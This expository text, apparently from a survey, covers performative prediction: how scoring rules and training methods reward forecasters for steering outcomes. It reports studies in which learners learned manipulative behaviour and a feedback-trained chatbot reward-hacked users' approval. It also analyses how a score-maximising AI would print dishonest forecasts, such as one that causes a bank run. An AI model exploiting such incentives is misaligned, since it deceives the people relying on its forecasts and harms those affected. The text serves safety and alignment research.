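The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one pile of probability into the other. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, which gives it one clear minimum, and its slope may change by at most β when the parameters or the data change by one unit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the model's distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

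For a single probability and squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the steepest slope of the reaction function, so the condition requires that slope to be below one. The bank with a deposit guarantee meets this condition because f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p has a slope of 0.5. Starting from a prediction of 90%, retraining gives 50%, 30%, 20% and then 15%, halving the distance to the fixed point of 10% each time.

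Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this theorem as an algorithmic counterpart of the earlier existence proofs for public forecasts. Unlike those proofs, it gives a way to reach the correct forecast, but it requires a stricter assumption about how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues also found that retraining may never settle if this assumption or any one of the theorem's other conditions fails.

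Later work relaxed some of the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, because people react to a forecast, not the weights behind it. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, reuse data from earlier rounds to reach stability in a broader class of problems. Reusing earlier data can also help with the wheat forecast. If the economist averages the last two prices instead of publishing the latest one, her forecasts after 120 and 80 are 100, 110, 95, 97.5 and 103.75, and they gradually approach 100.

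### Retraining the bank forecast

Suppose the newspaper prints the same forecast long enough to learn how often runs follow it, and then retrains. Under any strictly proper score, the best forecast for those data is the observed chance of a run, so

p(t+1) = f(p(t))

The slope of f is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Near a fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope. Forecasts near 10% or 90% therefore move closer to those values, while forecasts near 60% move away from it. The 60% forecast is still performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces would return 60%. The steepest slope is about 1.245, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

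| Rounds of retraining | First guess 59% | First guess 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 36.7% | 75.9% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 85.8% |
| 25 | 10.0% | 89.4% |

No step of this process compares a bank run with no bank run, yet a difference of two percentage points in the first guess determines whether the bank probably survives. Chance can easily produce a difference that large. If the newspaper based its first guess on 100 similar banks, sampling error alone would be about five points.

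Outside events can also push a forecast across 60%. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that change both because of the model and for unrelated reasons, and redefines stability and optimality for a target that keeps moving. In the bank example, a false rumour might briefly raise a settled forecast of 10% to 61%. Even after the rumour died, retraining would keep raising the forecast towards 90%.

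### What survives when influence is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong influence. He assumes that outcomes have at least a small component that the model doesn't affect, which he calls a stable signal. His example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time after a prediction h is

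α × (quality) + β × h

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, so the platform's prediction has nine times the weight of quality. One video deserves 10 minutes but starts with a prediction of 2, and a worse video deserves 5 but starts with 20. Each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 15 rounds the better video ranks first, and the predictions eventually approach 10 and 5.

If β is above one, plain retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which penalises large predictions. A penalty of strength δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With β at 1.5 and δ at 3, the predictions for the two videos settle at 0.4 and 0.2 minutes. The ranking is correct, but people watch the better video for 1.6 minutes. This is good enough for a platform that only wants a ranking, but not for a newspaper that prints probabilities. Oesterheld and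 colleagues reject regularised scores because such scores reward dishonest reports even when forecasts don't affect the outcome. For example, the same penalty would turn a 70% chance of rain into a forecast of 17.5%.

Hardt can recover the undistorted prediction if he knows β, and he shows that three successive models are enough to calculate β when the response is a straight line. The stable point can then be found without further retraining. The bank's reaction function is curved, so his guarantee doesn't cover it. If the newspaper used the shortcut anyway, after forecasts of 59%, 58.8% and 58.5%, it would forecast 60%. Plain retraining from the same forecasts leads to 10%. Both answers are honest, and which one the newspaper reaches depends on a technical decision about how to save time.

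### An outer loop that rewards influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning systems exploit their influence over their own future data. They say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and that it is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

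Their first test resembles Demski's concert example. At each step, a learner guesses two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the most accurate guess for both is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes all variation from the other at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make that guess, which is consistent with Demski's argument.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the size of each update. It trains many learners in parallel and, after a fixed interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the copies' settings. The inner training and the measure of error stayed the same, but large populations now often learned the manipulative guess. The outer loop ranked learners by their error at the end of the interval, when some were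 already benefiting from their earlier guesses.

Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so a learner that made a sacrifice to get an easier next question kept the benefit to itself. In the discussion of Demski's essay, the population of models shared that benefit.

The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced the current reward by half a point and added one point to the next. The designers set the agent to maximize only its present reward, so it should always have defected. It did so without an outer training loop, but when population-based training served as the outer loop, the agent often learned to cooperate, more so with larger populations and shorter intervals.

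Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step, so a longer planning horizon cannot explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also picked up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its present reward is usually higher. An agent that switches to defection gains for one step and gets copied, but its reward then falls because of that defection.

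This second mechanism needs no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although it too counted only the present reward. The cooperation depended on giving the agent an artificial memory of a defection that had gone badly and starting it as if it had just cooperated. Without that kind of start, the agent always learned to defect.

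The paper's proposed remedy was context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits the learner that takes its place. This reduced manipulation to near the level of ordinary training in both tests and stopped majority cooperation in every Q-learning run. But in small populations with an outer step after every move, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

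Context swapping did not work in their larger experiment, a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones and changed how likely that type of reader was to return. In 20 trials, recommenders trained with population-based training learned to predict clicks accurately sooner, but they also changed readers' interests more and changed the audience faster. The audience usually collapsed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good to exploit this incentive. Swapping probably failed because the copies of the site developed different audiences, so a recommender that suited one no longer suited the next.

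These experiments used tiny models in environments designed to include an incentive to manipulate. They show that changing the training procedure can make a well-behaved learner manipulative without changing its stated objective, but not how often this happens in large systems.

### Why reinforcement learning differs from correction

Oesterheld and colleagues identify a simpler way to reward influence. Suppose the newspaper prints a 55% chance of a bank run and then observes whether the run happens. Ordinary gradient training treats that outcome as fixed. A 55% forecast leads to a run only 53.8% of the time, so training lowers the forecast on average and, if continued, brings it to 10%.

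A policy gradient, the basis of much reinforcement learning, instead tries a range of forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Forecasts slightly above 55% have higher expected scores than those slightly below, because they push the chance of a run further from 50%. The newspaper's forecast therefore rises past 90% to the performatively optimal 100%. This ruins the bank, whereas the other method saves it with the same scoring rule and starting guess.

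Q-learning on randomly sampled forecasts has the same effect as the policy gradient, and so does searching for the training settings that produce the highest total score. Some methods are explicitly designed to have this effect. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes algorithms designed to anticipate how deployment will change the data.

Ordinary gradient training doesn't rule out a model influencing outcomes once it is in use. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a trained model might search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. It might also learn to aim for high scores while training on historical data, which it can't change, and keep that aim after deployment, when its forecasts can affect outcomes.

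### What present training methods reward

Language models go through several kinds of training, which differ in whether a forecast can affect its outcome and whether training gives credit for that effect.

| Training | Can the output affect what it is scored on? | Does training reward influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting fixed past text | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | No | No |
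| Reinforcement learning on open questions | Yes, if people act on the forecast before the event | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on users' reactions | Yes | Yes |
| Training later models on text shaped by earlier ones | Only through the next round's data | Not directly |

Reinforcement learning could reward a forecaster for influencing events, but when the training questions are already resolved, the forecaster has no chance to do so. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested a forecaster on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving it news headlines only up to the date of each forecast. The best version was more accurate and better calibrated than leading reasoning models of the time. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains an agent that researches the same event at several dates, and uses the final outcome to judge its decisions at all of them. This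 gives credit over a longer stretch of behaviour than training on a single forecast, but the agent still can't change a past event.

Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that past questions may already appear in a model's training text, so the model might remember an answer instead of forecasting it. Unresolved questions avoid this problem. Xu et al. describe a system called FutureWorld, in which a model gathers evidence about such questions and receives its reward once the outcome is known.

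Whether this training rewards influence depends on who sees the forecasts in the meantime. If nobody does, every forecast is like an erased answer from a counterfactual oracle, and honest reporting gets the highest reward. If the developers publish the forecasts or trade on them, the reward also reflects any effect the forecasts have on the event. Developers could therefore move from the safe case to the risky one without changing the training code.

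A model trained on users' reactions always influences its own training data, because users are reacting to its output. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to predict which answers would get a "Love" reaction, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a chatbot. In live tests, Love reactions rose by 28%. The researchers also reported reward hacking, in which the chatbot raised its reward in ways they had not wanted.

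*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studied a loop closer to repeated retraining. In each round, the researchers collected conversations between simulated users and the latest version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and trained the model on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Manipulative behaviour emerged. The researchers attribute it to imperfect feedback, so they expect it under any training method. Krueger and colleagues found that the method matters, but the two findings are compatible. In Krueger's tests, the benefit of manipulation came at a later step, which some methods ignore, whereas a flattering answer earns its thumbs-up immediately, so any method that reinforces well-rated answers will reinforce it.

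Neither the forecasting experiments nor the feedback experiments directly test whether a language model rewarded on live, published forecasts would learn to make them come true. The forecasting experiments used events that the model could not affect, and the feedback experiments measured influence on users' approval rather than on forecast events. The bank calculation gives a reason to expect an incentive, but outcome rewards are rare, delayed and noisy, so a model might need very many forecasts to discover a small effect.

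### Learning from text that earlier models influenced

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats language models that learn from their own output as another case of performative prediction, because each update can change the next training set. It develops methods to estimate how much the deployed model changes the data, and how uncertainty accumulates from one update to the next.

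Hardt analyzes what happens when each new training set mixes fresh human text with text from the latest model. If the model's share is λ, each round multiplies the gap between the model and human text by λ. With 90% synthetic text, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size after about 22 rounds. With no human text, λ is one and the model doesn't change, so it keeps its initial errors permanently.

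The result changes if developers keep all their old data, as many do. If they add one part human text for every nine parts synthetic text each round, the gap shrinks roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so cutting it tenfold takes about ten billion times as many rounds.

These theorems apply to models that fit unlimited data perfectly. Real models learn from finite samples, which can miss rare words and ideas. Hardt cites earlier work in which models degenerated after repeated training on generated text, and other work which found that fresh or accumulated human data can prevent this.

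In Hardt's model, training on later text doesn't reward an earlier model for having shaped that text, because each round only fits the data it receives. But he also assumes that the models don't affect the source of the human text. Suppose the newspaper's 90% forecast causes a run on the bank, and journalists report the bank's collapse. Their articles are new, accurate and written by people, and the next model will learn from them that the 90% forecast was right.

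## What scoring rules reward when a forecast changes the outcome, 2022 and 2023

Suppose the newspaper's AI knows exactly how depositors will react to each forecast, and prints whichever forecast has the highest expected score. If it were forecasting rain, which its forecast can't affect, a strictly proper score would make it honest. Oesterheld and colleagues found that when the forecast changes the outcome, the highest-scoring forecast is usually dishonest. They also found that an AI that may print only honest forecasts still scores better with some than with others. Both problems come from the shape that all strictly proper scores share.

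### The curve behind every proper score

A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q, and reports q, can expect some score G(q). Under the quadratic score for a yes-or-no event,

G(q) = q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 1 when q is 0% or 100%, and 0.5 when q is 50%. The graph is U-shaped because a forecaster who is sure of the outcome expects to score higher than one who can only guess.

In 2007 the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed that a score is strictly proper if and only if it comes from a strictly convex curve G, one that bends upwards everywhere, through the formula

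S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p)

Here p is the report, q is the actual probability and g(p) is the slope of G at p. With more than two outcomes, p, q and g(p) are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

On a graph, reporting p selects the straight line that touches the curve at p, and the forecaster's expected score is the height of that line at the actual probability q. A convex curve never dips below a line that touches it, so the best choice is the line that touches at q, which means reporting q. In the earlier rain example, announcing 90% selects a line with a height of 0.82 and a slope of 1.6 at that point. At the true chance of 70%, the line's height is 0.82 − 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.50, compared with the expected score of 0.58 from announcing 70%.

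When people react to the forecast, q becomes f(p), and changing the report moves both the line and the point on it. For the quadratic score, a little algebra gives

S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − 2(p − f(p))²

The first part depends only on how predictable the outcome becomes, and the second is a penalty for error. A weather forecaster can improve the score only by reducing the error, while the bank's forecaster can also change how predictable the outcome is. Every proper score can be split this way, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the general version of the split.

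| Printed chance of a run | Resulting chance | Predictability part | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

Forecasting 100% instead of 90% worsens the score by 0.006 through lost accuracy but improves it by 0.078 by making the outcome more predictable. The best-scoring forecast at the calm end is about 3%, which is also dishonest.

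### Why the best forecast is usually dishonest

The pattern in the table is general. If the forecaster raises the report p slightly, the expected score for a yes-or-no event changes at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p)

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function and g′(p) is the rate at which the slope of G changes. At an honest forecast f(p) equals p, so the first term vanishes. The second is zero only if people don't react to small changes in the forecast, or if the forecast happens to lie at the bottom of the U, which is 50% for the quadratic score.

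For the bank, the expected score changes with the forecast at a rate of −0.64 at 10%, 0.49 at 60% and 1.02 at 90%. Raising the forecast from 90% to 91% therefore adds about 0.01 to the expected score. For each of these three honest forecasts, a slightly different forecast has a higher expected score.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if the reaction function is drawn at random from a distribution over smooth functions, the probability is zero that any honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% has the best score. The conditions exclude cases where the public reacts only when the forecast crosses a threshold. In those cases, the reaction function is flat between thresholds, so an honest forecast can score best.

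One might blame the bank's depositors for reacting so strongly. But for every strictly proper score, and every honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function with a slope below one that leaves this as the only honest forecast and still gives some other forecast a higher score. Their proof starts from an imaginary world where every forecast comes true, so that the forecaster can simply pick a point higher up the curve G. They then pull all outcomes slightly towards one value, p*:

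f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*

Now p* is the only honest forecast. But if the pull α is small, the more extreme forecast is still nearly right and keeps most of its advantage. With p* at 60% and α at 0.1, a forecast of 100% makes the event 96% likely and has an expected score of 0.92, while the honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.52.

The deposit guarantee, under which f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p, doesn't make honesty optimal either. The only honest forecast is 10%, which scores 0.82. Forecasting 0% lowers the chance of a run to 5% and scores 0.90. This false forecast would benefit depositors, but the scoring rule would reward exaggeration just as much if the likely outcome were a bad one.

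### How large the errors can get

At the best forecast between 0% and 100%, the rate of change above must be zero. Rearranging gives the size of the error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p)

For the quadratic score, the last factor is p − 0.5, so the error is larger when people react more strongly and when the forecast is further from 50%. If the slope of the reaction function never exceeds L in size, the error can't exceed L/2. The limit for the logarithmic score is about 0.22L. The best forecast under the quadratic score is often exactly 0% or 100%, whereas under the logarithmic score the penalty for a forecast of 100% is unlimited if the event doesn't happen.

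In simulations with straight-line reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors can reach these limits for slopes up to 0.5. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the only honest forecast is 51%. The forecast with the highest expected quadratic score is then 100%, although the event has only a 75.5% chance of happening. This forecast is off by more than 24 percentage points, yet it raises the expected score only from 0.500 to 0.510. A perfect maximiser would still choose it, but most learning systems would struggle to detect such a small gain.

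Conversely, a forecast can be almost accurate but lead to a very different future from the one an honest forecast would produce. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the chance of the event rises from 2.4% to 80% as the forecast rises from 0% to 80%, and stays at 80% for any higher forecast. The only honest forecast, or fixed point, is 80%, which has a quadratic score of 0.68. Forecasting 0% produces a 2.4% chance and scores higher, at 0.952. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find an error of only 2.4 percentage points, even though the forecast was 80 points below the honest one. A unique fixed point is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a forecaster that only has to be nearly honest may still have many forecasts to choose from.

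### A score that keeps yes-or-no forecasts accurate

The error formula suggests a remedy, which is to choose a curve G that makes g(p)/g′(p) small everywhere. An exponential curve does this:

G(p) = (2/K)e^(Kp)

Its slope is 2e^(Kp), and the slope's rate of change is K times the slope, so the ratio of the slope to its rate of change is 1/K at every forecast. The error is then at most L/K. A designer who knows how strongly people can react may force the error below any chosen limit by raising K.

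The bank's reaction function has a maximum slope of about 1.25, so keeping errors within one percentage point requires a K of 125. The penalty for a given misreport is proportional to e^(Kq), where q is the actual probability, so it is about a billion times as large at two-thirds as at one-half. If the newspaper stood to lose one cent for a misreport at one-half, it would stand to lose about $11 million for the same misreport at two-thirds. An AI trained on this score would learn to forecast well near two-thirds but would have almost no incentive to do so near one-half.

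Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a proper score guarantees small errors against all reactions up to a given strength, its stakes must vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Leaving out forecasts near 0% and 100% doesn't help, because the factor is already huge between, say, 25% and 75%.

### Why three outcomes are harder than two

The remedy fails altogether when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose candidates A, B and C have chances of 50%, 25% and 25% after an honest forecast, but a pollster instead announces 50%, 30% and 20%. B's supporters see no need for an alliance with C, so alliance talks collapse and the chances become 52%, 24% and 24%. If the opposition hadn't reacted, the false forecast would have lowered the pollster's expected quadratic score by 0.005. Because A's lead grew, the false forecast has an expected score of 0.380, compared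 with 0.375 for the honest one.

The pollster was accurate about A to within two points and lied mainly about how the rest was divided. With only two outcomes, a predictor can't lie this way, because any misreport changes the one probability that matters.

The general proof treats G as a surface above a triangle whose points are the possible forecasts. Moving the forecast along a contour line leaves G unchanged, but it incurs a penalty that depends on how sharply the contour bends. A contour that runs around the middle of the triangle can't bend sharply everywhere. On some nearly straight stretch, the penalty for misreporting along the contour is small compared with the gain from a reaction that moves the outcome toward higher G. Making the surface steeper increases the gain along with the penalty.

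Every proper score must therefore sometimes permit an error of at least a certain size, which depends on how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast. This minimum error shrinks only in proportion to the strength of the reaction. The exponential score is of little practical use because most interesting questions have more than two answers, and a language model forecasting the next word has tens of thousands.

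Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes to see how large errors typically are. They generated 1,000 random reaction functions and computed the best quadratic forecast for each, except in 52 runs that they stopped for taking more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another is a distance of about 0.1. Half the errors were below 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138. The best forecast was on average 0.152 away from the honest one.

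Errors tended to be larger when reactions were stronger, with a correlation of 0.31. They were more strongly correlated, at 0.41, with how far the honest forecast was from an even split among the five outcomes. These averages describe a perfect maximiser facing reactions that a computer drew at random, and nobody has fitted the model to a real audience.

### Which honest forecast scores best

If the newspaper's editors can guarantee honesty and the AI may choose only among fixed points, then q equals p, the term g(p)·(q − p) disappears, and the expected score is G(p). Since G is strictly convex, three or more fixed points on the same line can't all have the same expected score.

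The bank's middle forecast always loses. A 60% forecast is a weighted average of the other two:

60% = 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 90%

A strictly convex curve is lower at an average of two points than the same average of its heights there, so

G(60%) < 0.375 G(10%) + 0.625 G(90%)

This would be impossible if 60% scored at least as well as both 10% and 90%, so every strictly proper score ranks at least one of them above 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, with any number of outcomes, the highest-scoring honest forecast is always an extreme one, meaning that it is not a mixture of other honest forecasts.

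Whether calm or panic scores higher depends on details unrelated to the depositors' interests. Under the quadratic score, 10% and 90% tie at 0.82 because they are equally far from 50%. If the bank were slightly weaker, so that its calm fixed point was at 20% and the other two were unchanged, calm would score 0.68 and panic would still score 0.82.

| Honest forecast | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|
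| 20% | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

An honest AI that maximises its score now prints 90% and probably brings down the bank. If the calm fixed point were at 10% and the panic one at 80%, the same AI would print 10% and probably save the bank. Rewording the question can change which forecast gets printed under the editors' policy of choosing the lowest honest figure, but it doesn't change the AI's choice, which depends on how predictable the outcome is.

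The exponential score is also biased, because its curve rises all the way from 0% to 100%, so among honest forecasts the largest probability always scores highest. With K at 125 and the original reaction function, the highest-scoring forecast gives a run a probability of about 91%, and the resulting chance differs from that by only half a percentage point. If the designer builds the curve on the chance of survival instead, the highest-scoring forecast is that a run is unlikely. A designer who wants only accurate forecasts still has to decide, perhaps without noticing, which outcome the score will favour.

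A designer could also make this choice openly. Adding a bonus of 0.3 to the AI's score whenever the bank survives keeps the score strictly proper, because the bonus doesn't depend on the AI's report when forecasts can't affect the event. For the weaker bank, the bonus raises the expected score of the 20% forecast to 0.92 and that of the 90% forecast to 0.85. The AI then gives the 20% forecast, but only because it now has a stake in the bank's survival, which a disinterested predictor isn't supposed to have.

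### Fixed pay and the threat of an audit

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits to catch experts who misreport. In his model, an event has an underlying probability p, and an expert announces a probability r, which may differ from p. The chance that an audit exposes the expert grows with the distance between r and p, and exposure carries a fixed penalty c.

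Chan considered two ways people might react to a forecast. In the "drift" model, the probability of the event moves a fraction α of the way towards the announced probability, as when a forecast of high inflation leads people to buy early. In the "reversion" model, a confident announcement makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.

In both models, the threat of an audit never makes a predictor fully honest under a strictly proper score, however large the penalty, unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. For a small lie, the chance of exposure grows roughly with the square of the lie's size, while the gain grows in direct proportion to it, so a small enough lie is always worthwhile.

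For the drift model, with the penalty −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't, Chan calculated the best announcement exactly. When the expected cost of an audit is (k/2)(r − p)² and k is large enough, it is

r = p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α)

with the result cut off at 0% and 100%. Suppose the underlying chance is 70% and α is 0.5. With k at 2, the expert announces 80% and the chance becomes 75%. With k at 20, the announcement is 71%. Large penalties bring the expert close to the truth without ever quite getting there.

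In the reversion model, the expert understates the chance instead. If a candidate has an underlying 80% chance of winning and the expert announces 80%, supporters relax and the chance falls to 69%. Without audits, the forecast with the best expected quadratic score is about 68%, which leaves the chance at 76%. The fixed point, where the announcement still matches the chance after people react to it, is about 73%. Oesterheld and colleagues would count only that forecast as honest. Chan's audit would punish it, because he compares the announcement with the chance before anyone reacted and so would count only 80% as honest.

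Chan's own solution is to pay the expert a fixed amount whatever happens and keep the audits. The expert's announcement then affects only the risk of exposure, which is lowest when the expert reports the true probability. The expert also gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict. Chan suggests this resembles paying a human adviser a salary, and acknowledges that nobody knows how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. A harder problem is that the chance of exposure depends on how far the announcement is from the true probability, so the auditor must already know something about the probability the expert was hired to provide.

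### Scoring the error alone

Boeken and colleagues propose dropping the predictability part of the score and penalizing the forecaster only for the gap between p and f(p). They found that two outcomes following the same forecast are enough for an unbiased estimate of the squared gap, even though only the forecaster knows f(p).

For two outcomes their estimate simplifies to the product of the two errors. Suppose the newspaper prints the same forecast p for two similar banks, and y₁ and y₂ are 1 for a bank that has a run and 0 for one that doesn't. The penalty is

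(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

If the newspaper prints a correct forecast of 60%, both banks have runs 36% of the time, for a penalty of 0.16. Exactly one has a run 48% of the time, for a penalty of −0.24, and neither does 16% of the time, for a penalty of 0.36. The average penalty is zero, as it would be for a correct forecast of 10% or 90%. A forecast of 100% would have an average penalty of about 0.003. All three honest forecasts are now equally good, and every dishonest one is worse. This solves both problems, and it works for any number of outcomes for which someone can construct a suitable estimate.

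This method requires the outcomes to be independent. If a run at one bank can spread to the other, the average penalty includes an extra term for their tendency to fail together. If they always fail together, y₁ equals y₂, the penalty is (y₁ − p)², and the preference for predictable outcomes returns in full. The method therefore suits banks poorly, and it suits a national election even less because the election happens only once. It would work better for medical forecasts about many separate patients.

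A score based only on error gives the AI no reason to favour a run, but it doesn't determine which of the three honest forecasts the AI makes, so the AI could still choose among them based on a preference of its own.

### Evidential and causal forecasters

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with unstated beliefs. In epistemic decision theory, a person chooses degrees of belief to be accurate, much as an ordinary decision-maker chooses actions to get what they want. Oesterheld and colleagues connect their results to philosopher Hilary Greaves's 2013 work on cases where the facts depend on what a person believes.

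In one of her cases, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain the first child is there, each of the ten comes out with a probability of 50%. If she is certain the child is not there, all ten come out. Under the quadratic score, Emily expects a total of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 if she believes her eyes. If she denies what she sees, she scores −1 on the first child but can be certain about the other ten, for a total of −1 + 10 = 9. Most people would still call the denial irrational.

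Emily's case and the exaggerated rain forecast that made the next day's question easy both depend on beliefs about several things at once. The bank example shows that a single yes-or-no forecast is enough.

An evidential reasoner judges each forecast by what is likely to happen given that they make it. They therefore maximise S(p, f(p)), so a newspaper that reasons this way prints 100%. A causal reasoner can instead hold the chance of a run fixed while choosing a forecast, then update that chance and choose again. Like retraining, this process can stop only at a fixed point.

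Oesterheld and colleagues express the difference as a game. One player picks the forecast p and gets S(p, q). The other picks an estimate q and gets S(q, f(p)). If they choose at the same time, then in equilibrium p = q = f(p), so p is a fixed point. If the first player moves first and knows that the second will respond with q = f(p), its best move is the forecast that maximises S(p, f(p)), which takes into account the forecast's influence on the outcome.

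The label "causal" is slightly misleading for a newspaper, because a printed forecast causes depositors to withdraw their money, and an ordinary causal reasoner would count that effect. The causal approach leads to fixed points only if the forecaster thinks that its choice affects its score directly but has no causal effect on the chance of a run. That would make sense if depositors had their own copy of the software and acted on its output before the paper came out. The printed number would then match the one they had already seen, without causing any of their withdrawals. When a forecast is openly published, causal reasoning alone won't make the forecaster ignore its effect on depositors; that takes a deliberate restriction, such as a stop-gradient.

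### Would a trained predictor maximise its expected score?

All of these theorems describe a forecaster that knows f and finds the best forecast without error. Whether training produces anything like this forecaster is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as good performance under the training objective.

Learning theorists often measure an algorithm by its regret, the amount by which some alternative would have outscored it. Oesterheld and colleagues compare each forecast with the one that would score best given the probability the forecast produced. If the newspaper prints 100% for the bank, the best alternative is 94.6%, so its expected regret is about 0.006. If it prints 10%, 60% or 90%, its expected regret is zero. They prove that, under some technical conditions, an algorithm's average regret approaches zero over time if and only if its average error does,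 although its forecasts may keep jumping between fixed points forever. Other researchers score each alternative on the outcomes it would itself have caused. By that measure, the newspaper has positive regret for every forecast except 100%. Two developers who both minimise regret could therefore build predictors with opposite incentives if they define regret differently.

Noise also affects what a learner picks up if it only tries different forecasts on many similar banks and compares their average scores. Forecasting 100% scores 0.072 higher on average than forecasting 90%, but single scores vary by almost half a point either way. The learner would need about 335 banks for each forecast before the difference reached twice its standard error. It would need only about 12 for each to discover that 90% beats 60%. In this example, the preference between the two honest forecasts, 90% and 60%, is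 therefore much easier to learn than the preference for 100% over 90%, and an accuracy check can't detect it.

If a predictor could reason about its readers and were trying to get a high score, it wouldn't need any of those trials, but it might not be trying to get one. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an AI trained only on historical data, where forecasts had no effect. It could learn to make its forecast agree with its model of the world without learning to consider what the forecast would change. If the model were good enough to include readers' reactions, the forecast and the model would each adjust to the other until they agreed at a fixed point. They expect such a predictor to be safer than one that maximises its score, since it wouldn't select the fixed point to serve a goal.

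## Competing predictors and forecasts that guide a decision, up to 2025

People often ask for a forecast to help them make a decision, and the forecast then affects the outcome through that decision. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and 20% with it. As with the health agency's vaccination campaign, no forecast for these patients can be correct. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, as close as a predictor can get to 90% without triggering the extra care.

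The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, the chance of death with the care and the chance without it. Each forecast takes the decision as given, so announcing the forecast doesn't make it wrong. The honest answers are 20% with the care and 90% without it. But the hospital will compare the two numbers to decide whether to give the care, so the predictor can still influence which forecast is tested against the outcome.

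### A lie that nobody can check

Suppose the hospital always picks the option with the lower forecast chance of death. It gives the predictor the quadratic score for that option only, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other.

| Forecast with care | Forecast without care | Hospital's choice | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 90% (honest) | Care | 0.68 |
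| 95% (false) | 90% (honest) | No care | 0.82 |

The predictor scores 0.14 higher by making the care look useless, because death is easier to predict without it. The false forecast of 95% does not lower its score, since the hospital never gives the care and so never learns that the forecast was wrong. An auditor would find a perfect record, with 90% of untreated patients dying as forecast.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. In their example, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has 25%. If an expert understates the better action's chance as 20%, the decision maker chooses the other action, and the expert's expected logarithmic score rises from −0.69 to −0.56. They proved that no symmetric score, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action that looks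 best. Such a score rewards predictability whether the likely outcome is survival or death, so the option that is worse for the patient will sometimes earn the expert a higher expected score.

### Paying for good outcomes

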